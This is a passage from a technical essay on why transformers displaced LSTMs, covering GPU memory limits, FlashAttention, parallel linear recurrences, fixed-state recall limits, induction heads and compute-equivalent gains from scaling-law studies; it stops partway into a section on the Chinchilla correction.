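A GPU can do arithmetic much faster than it can fetch numbers from its main memory. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes Nvidia's A100 GPU, whose main memory holds 40 to 80 gigabytes and delivers 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second. Each of the GPU's 108 processors also has 192 kilobytes of on-chip memory, and together these memories deliver about 19 terabytes per second.

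When a chip multiplies one vector by a matrix of weights, it loads every weight and uses it once. If it multiplies 1,000 vectors by the same matrix, it can use each weight 1,000 times per load, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. During training, a transformer can multiply the vectors for all the tokens in a text by a weight matrix in one large operation. An LSTM computes its state one token at a time, so it has only one state vector to multiply at each step, or a few if the program processes several texts together.

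*M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes two further problems with running recurrent networks on GPUs. First, a GPU splits a matrix product among its processors, but every processor needs the whole result for the next step, so the results go out to main memory and back at each token. Second, the GPU's matrix multiplication units work on blocks of fixed size. If a block has room for 16 texts and only 4 fit in memory, padding fills the rest and 75% of the arithmetic in the recurrence is wasted.

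The standard implementation of attention spends most of its time moving data to and from the GPU's main memory rather than multiplying matrices. It writes out the full table of scores, reads it back for the softmax, writes out the weights, and reads them again to average the values. Dao and his co-authors avoided this traffic with FlashAttention, a program that never stores the full table. It loads the keys and values in blocks small enough for the on-chip memory and keeps running totals to compute the softmax.

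In a simplified version of the method, applied to the "Rivers have banks" example, "Rivers" and "have" form one block and "banks" another. The exponentials for the first block are 16.92 and 1.00, so the running total is 17.92, and the values multiplied by their exponentials add up to (169.2, 10.0). The second block adds 4.11 to the total and (41.1, 41.1) to the sum of values. Dividing (210.3, 51.1) by 22.03 gives (9.55, 2.32), exactly the output of the ordinary calculation. The real program also subtracts the largest score so far, to keep the exponentials from growing too large, and rescales the totals when it finds a larger score.

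For a medium-sized GPT-2 on texts of 1,024 tokens, FlashAttention cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and attention time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. It did this even though it used more arithmetic, 75.2 billion operations instead of 66.6 billion, because it recomputes the scores when it needs them for the gradients. Training GPT-2 as a whole was up to three times as fast as with the usual software. The arithmetic still grows with the square of the text's length, according to the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), but the memory needed now grows only in proportion to the length.

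The bottleneck has moved again on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, because matrix multiplication became twice as fast while the units that compute exponentials improved more slowly. The fourth version of FlashAttention therefore approximates exponentials with polynomials, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) report a further speedup of 7.3% on average, partly from removing the rescaling of the running totals in most cases.

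### Writing is still one token at a time

A transformer can train on all positions in parallel only because the training text already exists. It can process a prompt in one pass for the same reason, but it has to generate its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the tokens already picked. A 1,000-token answer therefore takes 1,000 passes through the network, as it would with an LSTM.

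Generating each new token also requires the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Systems store these in a key-value cache, which avoids recomputing them but grows with the text. A language model with the dimensions of the 2017 base model would store a key and a value of 512 numbers each in every one of its six layers, or 6,144 numbers per token. A six-layer LSTM of the same width has a state of 6,144 numbers in total, regardless of the text's length.

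For a larger hypothetical model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, at two bytes per number, the cache takes about half a megabyte per token. At 100,000 tokens it takes 52 gigabytes, most of the memory of a large A100. Many current models shrink the cache by letting several heads share the same keys and values, but it still grows with every token.

Transformers have an advantage in training but a disadvantage in use once texts get long. *SDG* (2026) reports that, on one Nvidia H200, a model with full attention took 18.34 seconds to produce its first token from a 256,000-token prompt. Two models that alternated recurrent layers with attention over only about the last 2,000 tokens took 1.75 and 1.91 seconds. Their time for each later token stayed nearly constant for prompts from 512 to 512,000 tokens.

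### Parallel training without attention

The main objection to the premise is that other designs can train in parallel too. For convolutional networks, Martin and Cundy cite gains in training speed of up to a factor of ten over recurrent ones. Some recurrent networks can also train in parallel, if the state update is linear:

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + x_t$$

The multiplier $a_t$ may differ from token to token and depend on the token itself, but it must not depend on the state. Two steps of this kind combine into one step of the same kind. If the first multiplies the state by $a$ and adds $x$, and the second multiplies by $b$ and adds $y$, together they multiply by $ab$ and add $bx + y$. The parallel scan uses the fact that a program can compute this combined step before it knows the incoming state.

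Take four steps with every multiplier equal to 0.5, inputs of 4, 2, 6 and 8, and a starting state of 0. In order, the states are 4, then 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4, then 0.5 × 4 + 6 = 8, then 0.5 × 8 + 8 = 12. The scan needs two rounds:

| Round | Steps 1 and 2 | Steps 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $h_1$ = 4 is known, so $h_2$ = 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4 | Combined: multiply by 0.25, add 0.5 × 6 + 8 = 11 |
| 2 | Finished | $h_3$ = 0.5 × 4 + 6 = 8 and $h_4$ = 0.25 × 4 + 11 = 12 |

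All the calculations in a round can run at the same time. Each doubling of the text adds one round, so 1,000 tokens take about 10 rounds. The shortcut doesn't work for an LSTM because it applies a nonlinear function to the state at every step, and two such steps in a row can't be combined into a single step of the same form.

The scan does more arithmetic in total than the sequential program. If the multipliers are full matrices, combining two steps also means multiplying two matrices, which can cancel the speedup. Martin and Cundy therefore used one multiplier for each entry of the state. On a 2017 GPU, their scan was about 17 times slower than the sequential program at 16 steps, between roughly equal in speed and three times faster at 4,096, and 18 to 42 times faster at 65,536. In complete networks, the scan made training up to nine times faster at the longest length but slightly slower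 at 256 tokens.

"Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length" appeared three months after the transformer paper. It used a scan method from 1990 and linear recurrent networks that others had proposed in 2016 and 2017. Researchers who wanted parallel training in 2017 therefore had at least three ways to get it.

Linear recurrence and attention both give up some of what an LSTM can compute. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) tested single recurrent or attention layers on parity, the task of telling whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. Nonlinear recurrent layers scored 100%, attention 53% and Mamba-2, a linear recurrence, 51%, where guessing would give 50%. The task is easy for a network that updates a state at every symbol. A transformer can get around such limits by writing out intermediate steps, but this makes the computation sequential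 again.

Danieli and his co-authors also found a way to train nonlinear recurrent networks in parallel, using Newton's method. Their program starts with a guess for the network's states at every position in a text, replaces the nonlinear update with a linear approximation around that guess, solves the linear version with a scan, and repeats from the improved guess. Three repetitions were enough, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes around 30 rounds of scanning instead of 1,000 sequential steps. The program ran up to 665 times as fast as a plain sequential one, and they used it to train LSTM variants with 7 billion weights that were comparable in quality to a transformer.

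Those LSTMs were simplified so that each entry of the state depended only on its own past, and other layers had to mix the entries. Mishra and colleagues object that this takes away much of the network's power, and that nobody knows in advance how many repetitions a new design will need. The method also breaks down when small errors in the state grow from step to step, as *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) explains for chaotic systems.

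Kumar and Isola (2026), in *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence*, removed the chain of steps from the main stage of training. They trained a transformer to compress the text so far into a fixed-size memory, from which a second transformer had to predict what came next. They then trained the recurrent network to produce each memory from the previous memory and the next token. Since the first transformer supplies the correct memory at every position, the recurrent network can learn any step without first computing the earlier ones.

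When the recurrent network later runs on its own memories, its small errors add up. Kumar and Isola correct this in a shorter, sequential second stage. On children's stories and on images read pixel by pixel, the method generally needed less sequential computation than ordinary training to reach the same quality. The experiments were small, with each run limited to a day on one GPU, and the method failed on standard stacked LSTMs. The results are also weak evidence that language models could have worked without attention, because the teacher was a transformer.

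On ordinary training runs, softmax attention remains fast. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) compares models of 340 million weights on the H100. The softmax model processed 188,000 tokens per second on each GPU, while Gated DeltaNet, a leading form of linear attention, processed 144,000. Two new linear designs reached 190,000, and a third only 77,000, so a design that needs fewer operations on paper isn't always faster to train. Softmax attention does slow down more on longer sequences. In *SDG*'s tests, as length rose from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, full attention lost more speed than recurrent models based on Gated DeltaNet did.

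### Winning on the available hardware

A design's speed depends on the chip it runs on. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that research ideas often win because they suit the hardware and software of their day, not because they are better. Her main example is neural networks. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at large matrix multiplications, and deep networks succeeded only after researchers began using GPUs, which had been developed for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats, and a year later another group did the same with two cores and four GPUs.

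Hooker doesn't discuss transformers, but *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends her argument to them and warns that chips built for transformers could make rival designs harder to develop. There is a good case that her argument applies. The transformer turned language modelling into the operation that GPUs did best, and Mishra and colleagues count efficient implementations among the main reasons for attention's success. Programmers have since spent years improving FlashAttention, while Mishra and colleagues' program for their own recurrent layer still spends much of its time on memory traffic that they think a better version could avoid. Comparisons of training speed therefore reflect the work put into each implementation as well as the designs themselves.

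It is much harder to say whether recurrent networks would have won on other chips, and Hooker concedes that such alternative histories are difficult to model. The LSTM's handicap was real on any hardware sold in 2017. But convolutions suited GPUs too, and linear recurrences do most of their computation in large matrix multiplications. Parallel training and a good fit with the hardware can therefore explain why the transformer displaced the LSTM, but not why it did better than designs that had both. That part of the case for self-attention has to rest on how well it uses the earlier text.

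## Direct access to earlier text

A transformer can read any earlier token directly, while an LSTM must rely on its fixed-size state. Direct access improves a language model only if predicting text often requires exact details from far back and networks with a fixed-size state lose those details.

### What a fixed-size state can hold

Copying is a simple test of memory: a model reads a text and then writes it out again. Take a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, which is $2^{16}$, so that each random token carries 16 bits. There are $2^{16n}$ possible texts of $n$ tokens. A recurrent network whose state has $b$ bits can finish reading in at most $2^b$ different states, and everything it writes afterwards depends only on that state. Two texts that lead to the same state therefore get the same copy, which is wrong for at least one of them. The network can copy at most $2^b$ of the texts correctly,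 so for a random text

$$P(\text{correct copy}) \le \frac{2^b}{2^{16n}} = 2^{\,b-16n}$$

A state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each has 32,000 bits, exactly enough for 2,000 tokens of 16 bits each. With 2,001 tokens, the chance of copying the text correctly is at most 1 in 65,536. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved this bound for every network with a fixed-size state in *Repeat After Me* (2024). A better update rule or more weights can't raise this limit, because the weights are the same for every text.

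Attention avoids the limit because its stored keys and values grow with the text. A language model with the dimensions of the 2017 base model stores 98,304 bits for each token (6,144 numbers of 16 bits each), while the token itself carries only 16 bits. Jelassi and colleagues also designed a two-layer transformer that copies text by finding where the last few tokens occurred in the original and outputting the token that came next. This method can fail only if the same run of tokens occurs twice in the original. In a random string of 300 letters, the chance that any run of five repeats is at most $300^2/26^5$, or about 0.8%.

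The bound matters less for real language models because random tokens are the worst case, and ordinary text is partly predictable and so takes fewer bits to store. The softmax model trained in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) had a loss of about 2.4 nats, or 3.4 bits, per token on educational web text. A random token from its vocabulary of 32,000 carries 15 bits, so a state could in principle hold about four times as many tokens of real text as random tokens.

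States can also be large: one layer of the linear attention models in the same experiments has a state of about 130,000 numbers. At 16 bits each, these numbers could theoretically store more than 100,000 random tokens. The models trained on texts of only 4,096 tokens, so the proof does not rule out perfect recall at that length.

### Copying in practice

Jelassi and colleagues trained a transformer and Mamba, a recurrent design from 2023 with a linear state update, to copy random strings of letters. Both models had about 160 million weights. The researchers also trained an LSTM of about 40 million weights, the largest they could get to work. On strings of up to 300 letters, Mamba needed about 100 times as many training examples as the transformer, and the LSTM did not learn the task at all.

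They then trained all the models on strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. The accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings were longer than in training, while the transformers' accuracy declined more slowly. A transformer with a position-encoding method designed for the lookup algorithm copied almost perfectly up to 1,000 letters. Its accuracy fell when the strings contained repeated runs of five or more letters, which suggests that it had learned something close to that algorithm.

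Fixed-state networks did much better when the search target came before the text. In another task, the model had to find a short run of letters in a string and output the piece of the string paired with it. When the run came after the string, the network had to store the whole string, and Mamba and the LSTM did badly on strings longer than those in training. Both handled the longer strings perfectly when the run came first and they only had to check for a match.

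The difference also appeared in language models trained on ordinary text. Pythia, a family of open transformers, was trained on the same data as Mamba models of similar size, which were generally slightly better at predicting it. Yet the smallest Pythia, with 410 million weights, copied passages of web text far better than the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion, and was better at finding a number in a phone book of 70 or more entries. Shuffling the words of a passage, which makes it harder to compress, reduced Mamba's copying accuracy more than Pythia's, and the largest Mamba failed on every shuffled passage of length 300.

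Part of this gap came from how researchers set up Mamba. Across more than 3,000 training runs, *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) found that Mamba learned to copy only within a narrow range of learning rates (the size of the training steps), while transformers learned across a wide range. The network's shape also mattered. A Mamba with 12 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers copied 0% of the strings correctly. Doubling the layers raised this to 16%, but widening the vectors to 1,408 numbers instead raised it to 100%, matching a transformer of the same size (150 million weights).

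### Recall in ordinary text

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, measured how much recall matters for next-token prediction. They trained 17 models of 70 million to 1.4 billion weights on the same data. Some used attention, and the others mostly used gated convolutions, which use learned filters to combine tokens over long distances and then multiply the result by another set of numbers. To isolate recall, they picked out the last token of any pair that had already occurred in the text but was rare in the training data. If a text has mentioned Tim Rice and "Tim" comes up again, a model can predict "Rice" by recalling the pair, which researchers call associative recall.

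Such tokens made up only 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average gap between the convolutional models and attention. These are the losses, in nats, for one of the comparisons:

| Model | All tokens | Repeated rare pairs | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, 125 million weights | 2.40 | 0.77 | 2.52 |
| Hyena (gated convolution), 158 million weights | 2.45 | 1.61 | 2.51 |

The difference on repeated pairs is 0.84. Because these tokens make up 6.4% of the total, they add 0.05 to the average difference, which accounts for the entire overall gap. Even a Hyena model with 1.4 billion weights did worse on these tokens than an attention model with 70 million. Arora and colleagues traced the problem to Hyena's filters, which stay fixed after training and give the token ten places back the same weight in every text. To recall a pair, however, the model may need to look ten places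 back in one text and 400 in another.

Newer forms of linear attention can decide what to store and what to erase based on a text's content. Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated the analysis with four of them, in models of 340 million weights. Repeated rare pairs made up only 1.7% of the tokens this time, partly because the text and the tokens were different. The linear models' losses were 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than softmax attention's on these tokens, and between 0.02 lower and 0.04 higher on all the others.

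These designs therefore still have a recall gap, but the 82% figure does not apply to them. For Gated DeltaNet, the gap of 0.14 nats on 1.7% of the tokens adds about 0.002 to the overall loss, while the gap of 0.01 on the rest adds about 0.010. Kimi Delta Attention, the best of the four, had a slightly lower overall loss than softmax attention.

Attention's remaining advantage is mostly in finding exact matches far back in the text. When a rare word came up again after at least 512 tokens, the linear models' losses were 0.52 to 0.85 nats higher than softmax attention's if the same token preceded the word both times, but only 0.02 to 0.20 higher if a different one did. In a question-answering test with a similar result, Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answers in some documents so that a model had to take them from the text. With a normal question, softmax attention gave the new answer 16.4%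 of the time and Kimi Delta Attention 14.4%. When the prompt repeated the four words before the answer, the rates were 73.8% and 60.3%. Softmax attention was also clearly better at extracting facts from documents, so a gap that hardly affects the average loss can still matter to users.

### Too little memory or too little training

To test whether the linear models simply lacked memory, Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single layers only on recall. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, a layer could recall about one pair for every 32 numbers in its state, and with 32,768 tokens, about one for every 36. The number of weights made little difference. The state needed per pair therefore rises roughly with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) derives the same relationship for Mamba.

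These layers used their states inefficiently. To copy text, they needed about 30 numbers for each 12-bit token, which at 16 bits per number is 40 times the theoretical minimum. Even so, a layer the size of those in the language models retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs from a text of about 16,000 tokens, which is more exact recall than most texts require.

Ordinary training did not bring out this ability. The researchers gave two trained language models a passage followed by a second copy, and had them predict each token of the copy from the correct tokens before it. On passages of 2,048 tokens, the softmax attention model was 95.4% accurate and DeltaNet was 56% accurate. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet's accuracy fell to about 50%, which it could reach without having seen the passage before. After extra training on copying, the same DeltaNet was 99.8% accurate at that length, but its accuracy on text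 it had not read before fell from 49.4% to 22.4%.

A milder treatment during the last fifth of training did less damage. It repeated some sentences later in the same text and put more weight on tokens that were easier to predict with a long context. All four linear models then caught up with a normally trained softmax model on distant repeated pairs, but their average perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on two tests of ordinary text rose by 2.0. Softmax models also improved with the treatment, so they kept some of their lead when both kinds of model received it.

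Large models can fail even when the task needs hardly any memory. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) gave Mamba-2 models of 7 and 8 billion weights a name before the phone book, so they had to store only one number. Accuracy still fell as the phone book got longer. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled the larger model's accuracy on long phone books.

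The cause was a delay inside the network. A token's current vector determines how strongly each layer writes the token into its state. The vectors didn't clearly reflect which entry matched the name until nearly ten layers in, after important layers had already made their updates. When Yarden and colleagues made the layers write the ten digits of the right number more strongly, accuracy was almost perfect.

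Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, got a similar result in very small networks that had to find one of four pairs among many distractors. Gradually increasing the distance during training took the same network from chance accuracy, about 2%, to 100%. This worked in 7 of 10 runs, compared with 1 of 10 without the gradual increase.

At the lengths in these experiments, attention's advantage is mainly that it makes exact lookup easier to learn. Transformers learn it from next-token training, while fixed-state networks need careful tuning or special training. The limit on a fixed-state network's memory becomes decisive only for much longer texts. The case for attention was stronger in 2017, because the main recurrent alternative was the LSTM, which could not learn to copy 300 letters even in the 2024 experiments. Even *Mamba-3* (2026), which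 presents a newer recurrent model, predicts that linear layers will mostly appear in hybrid models that keep some attention layers for retrieval.

### Induction heads

Transformers can do this kind of lookup with a pair of attention heads, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. A head in an earlier layer copies information about the preceding token into each token's vector. A head in a later layer, called the induction head, then attends to an earlier token whose predecessor matches the current token.

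Suppose the text so far is "Tim Rice met Tim" and each word is one token. The query comes from the second "Tim". The scores below are invented, with 6 for a match and 0 otherwise:

| Token | Information from the earlier layer | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tim | no predecessor | 0 | 0.002 |
| Rice | came after "Tim" | 6 | 0.993 |
| met | came after "Rice" | 0 | 0.002 |
| Tim | came after "met" | 0 | 0.002 |

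The head puts nearly all its attention weight on "Rice", and its output raises the probability that "Rice" comes next. The same two heads work for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training, and at any distance within the context window.

A single ordinary layer can't do this because in the first layer the key for "Rice" contains no information about the word before it. Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by mixing each token's key with the previous token's key. With this change, one-layer models gained more from distant context, which had otherwise helped them little, and deeper models learned to use it earlier in training. Okpekpe and Orvieto later found the same effect in a recall task, where adding a short convolution to mix neighbouring tokens before attention raised a one-layer transformer's score from 2% to 99%.

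### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model can often learn a task from a few examples, without any change to its weights. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", it continues with "small". This is called in-context learning, and Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are responsible for most of it.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures a model's use of earlier text indirectly, as the difference between its loss at the 50th token of a text and at the 500th. The paper followed 34 transformers through training. In those with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed over the same period.

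"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also reports tests in which individual heads were switched off in small models. Without the induction heads, the benefit of a longer context shrank greatly, and in models with no feed-forward layers it almost disappeared. These results are causal evidence for the heads' role in small models. The paper reports no such tests for its full-scale models and describes the evidence there as correlational. Something else these models learned at the same time, such as how to combine information across layers, could have caused both the formation of induction heads and the greater benefit from longer context.

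Responding better to a longer text is also different from learning a task from examples. The answer "small" appears nowhere in the prompt above, so a head that only copies can't supply it. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task. Adding that output to a run without examples can make the model perform the task.

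They tested 12 models of up to 7 billion weights on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Removing function-vector heads sharply lowered accuracy. Removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads lowered it little more than removing random heads did, at least in models with more than 1 billion weights. Induction heads mattered more for the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, although the gap shrank in larger models.

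This probably explains some earlier findings. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reported that removing the 1% to 3% of heads in Llama-3-8B chosen for their induction scores lowered accuracy on word-pattern tasks by up to 18.3%. Some heads are both induction heads and function-vector heads, so removing heads based on their induction scores can remove function-vector heads as well.

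Induction heads might still help function-vector heads form, since Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads began training as induction heads. But *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes models trained without any reward for tokens that induction could predict. These models developed fewer and weaker induction heads but could still learn tasks whose answers were not in the prompt.

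There is therefore good evidence that induction heads help transformers reuse earlier text, but only weak evidence that they drive in-context learning in general. Function-vector heads are also attention heads, so in-context learning in transformers depends on attention. Other designs may still be able to learn from a prompt. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) found that Mamba came close to transformers on simple recall using a different mechanism, which apparently connects the paired items only at the last position.

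### What attention does less well

Access to all earlier text takes a lot of computation because the number of comparisons in attention grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 128,000 tokens takes 1,024 times as many comparisons as one of 4,000.

In a longer text, each attention head also divides its weight among more tokens. In the "Tim Rice" example, a score of 6 put 99% of the weight on the right token. If all the other scores stayed at 0, the same score would put 29% of the weight on that token among 1,000 tokens, and only 0.4% among 100,000. Putting half the weight on one token in 100,000 would take a score of about 11.5. Training can produce higher scores, but as the text grows, the right token's score has to exceed the others by more to keep the same weight.

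Models may also fail on texts longer than those they were trained on. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a softmax model to copy passages of up to 4,096 tokens. It copied passages up to that length perfectly but was only 3% accurate at 8,192 tokens. DeltaNet's accuracy declined more slowly and was still 62% at 16,384 tokens.

Commercial and open models accept much longer texts, but they too become less reliable as the text gets longer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents, and median accuracy fell by 10.4 percentage points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Most models also made up more answers to questions about things not in the documents. On *CL-bench* (2026), which requires models to learn and apply new knowledge from the prompt, the best model on contexts of more than 32,000 tokens was GPT-5.1, which solved only 16.2%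 of those tasks.

The decline can start much earlier. *General Decision Models* (October 2026) reported that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 lost accuracy between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. They did worst when the relevant sentence was near the middle of the text. Such tests compare whole systems, some of them hybrids, so they can't show how much of the decline is due to attention itself.

Lookup no longer appears to be the main weakness. *LEAPS* (2026) tested several abilities separately on inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Recall stayed fairly steady as the inputs grew, but performance fell much more on state tracking, where a model has to follow a long chain of changes and one missed step can spoil the answer. Reaching every earlier statement in one step is of limited help when the model has to combine many of them in the right order.

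## How much training compute the transformer saved

A transformer can train on all positions of a text at once and look up any earlier token. These two facts don't determine how much compute the transformer saves, or whether the saving grows with model size, as the premise about compute requires.

### Compute-equivalent gain and the scaling exponent

Researchers count training compute in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. A new method's compute-equivalent gain is the old method's training compute divided by the compute the new method needs to match its performance. If an LSTM reaches some loss after 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs and a transformer reaches the same loss after 10¹⁶, the transformer's gain at that loss is 8.

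The gain may be different at another loss. Over a wide range, the loss of a language model falls with training compute $C$ roughly according to a power law:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $E$ is the irreducible loss, which remains because text is never fully predictable. The coefficient $A$ sets the size of the reducible loss, which is the loss above $E$, and the scaling exponent $\alpha$ determines how fast the reducible loss shrinks as compute grows. With an exponent of 0.1, ten times the compute lowers the reducible loss by 21%, and halving it takes $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times the compute.

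If two methods have the same exponent, the gain is the same at every loss. If the new method's exponent is higher, the gain grows as the loss falls. Suppose an old method has an exponent of 1/15 and a new one has 1/10, and both reach a reducible loss of 4 nats with one unit of compute:

| Reducible loss | Compute, new method | Compute, old method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 32,768 | 32 |
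| 1 | 1.05 million | 1.07 billion | 1,024 |

The gain grows in proportion to $C^{\,\alpha_{new}/\alpha_{old}-1}$, where $C$ is the new method's compute. In this example, that is the square root of $C$. The old method does better below one unit of compute, so the design that does better in a small trial can be much worse at scale. A small error in either exponent also causes a large error in the estimated gain for a much bigger model.

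### Early comparisons with the LSTM

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found such power laws for transformers of up to 1.5 billion weights. When they divided the compute well between model size and training, the loss fell by about 11% for every tenfold increase in compute. At a fixed number of weights, varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent.

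"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also compared transformers with LSTMs trained on the same web text, both with a context of 1,024 tokens. At equal numbers of weights, the LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as the transformers did, but they did worse on later tokens. This fits the evidence on fixed-size states, since the LSTMs fell behind only where there was a lot of earlier text to use. But networks with the same number of weights can take different amounts of compute to train, so a compute-equivalent gain can't be calculated from this comparison.

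*Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) provides evidence from speech that the exponents differ. It trained LSTMs and transformers to predict roughly the next tenth of a second of sound in recordings of voice commands. The LSTM was better at small sizes, but the transformer's reducible error fell faster with compute, with an exponent of 0.197 compared with 0.167 for the LSTM. Halving that error therefore took 63.5 times the compute with the LSTM and 33.7 times with the transformer, so the transformer's compute advantage nearly doubled with each halving.

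*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calculates that the transformer reduced training compute for translation by a factor of 20 to 50, using figures that Vaswani and his co-authors published in 2017. The base transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs to train, against 7.7 × 10¹⁹ for the best earlier system in the comparison. The larger transformer took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ and did about as well as an ensemble of convolutional networks that took 1.2 × 10²¹. Training an ensemble takes several times as much compute as training one of its members, so part of the factor of 50 comes from comparing one network with several. Two comparisons against different systems also can't show whether the gain grows with scale.

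### An estimate from published models

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, including each model's size, amount of training data and loss on standard texts. They fitted a formula in which each passing year has the same effect as multiplying a model's size and data by constant factors. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

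Extrapolating this rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold from all improvements in methods. (Later work often gives the period as 2012 to 2023, the span of the data.) Ho and his co-authors called the extrapolation naive. They had observed no gain near that size in their data, and they warned that recent methods might help very little at the small scales of 2014.

They also estimated that the transformer contributed a 7.2-fold gain, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Successive gains multiply, so researchers measure their shares on a logarithmic scale, where two tenfold gains each make up half of a 100-fold total. By this measure, the transformer accounts for about 20% of the 22,000-fold gain, or nearly two years of progress.

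This estimate can't test whether the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The formula lowers the reducible loss of every transformer by the same proportion, 4.6%, and gives all architectures the same exponents, so the resulting gain is almost the same at every scale, 6.6 at 10²² FLOPs and 7.2 at 10²⁵. Ho and his co-authors also tried formulas with exponents that change over time. These predicted held-out results about as well, so the historical data don't show whether the advantage grows.

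The total of 22,000 may be far off. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that laboratories decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. If laboratories with better methods tend to use less data, the formula underestimates the effect of data and overestimates the effect of time. Controlled experiments put the exponent for data at about 0.37, but Ho and his co-authors' formula puts it at about 0.04, which would make their estimated rate of progress about nine times too high.

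Taken literally, a rate nine times lower would reduce 22,000 to about 3. Whitfill offers the ninefold figure only as a first pass, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. In Whitfill's simulations, the bias could also go the other way and hide progress. The 22,000 figure is therefore a poor target for other methods, though most later work uses it as one.

### Retraining the old designs

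Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a transformer with 3.6 million weights and current components, then put the older components back one at a time. Normalizing before each layer instead of after it gave a 1.87-fold gain. AdamW, which uses gradients to update the weights, gave a 1.67-fold gain over a simpler rule. Rotary position embeddings gave a 1.44-fold gain, and the newer type of feed-forward layer gave a 1.17-fold gain.

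These gains overlapped. When the researchers restored four old components at once, the resulting early-style transformer needed only 1.33 times as much compute, rather than the 3.55 times expected from the separate gains. They suggest that an old component works worse in a new design than it did alongside others from its time, so swapping in one at a time exaggerates its weakness.

To see whether any gain grows with scale, they then trained three families of models at a range of sizes: the current transformer, the early-style transformer, and an LSTM that followed a strong recipe from 2017. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million weights and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. All of them learned from the same web text, and the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each family. They set the irreducible loss at 1.9 nats and fitted a power law to the rest. The last column below follows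 from the exponents:

| Model family | Scaling exponent | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | about 31,000 times as much |
| Early-style transformer | 0.089 | about 2,400 times as much |
| Current transformer | 0.093 | about 1,700 times as much |

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the changes since 2017 that Gundlach and his co-authors tested mostly give a fixed gain. The LSTM's exponent is clearly lower. The current transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 nats (3.4 above the irreducible loss) and 29 at 4.4 nats. These figures come from the fitted curves. Comparing individual training runs at 5.3 nats gives a gain of 5.9 instead of 7.9.

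Extending the curves to the compute that notable models used in 2017 gives a gain of about 77-fold. That is somewhat above the 20- to 50-fold gain that Sanderson and colleagues calculated from translation, and close to the 61-fold gain that Ho and his co-authors quote from Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who compared the transformer with a 2014 translation system. The rough agreement is encouraging, but those estimates come from a different task and compare the transformer with different models.

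### The Chinchilla correction

Gundlach and his co-authors extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs for 2023. They also accounted for the poor rule that transformer builders had followed for some years when allocating compute.

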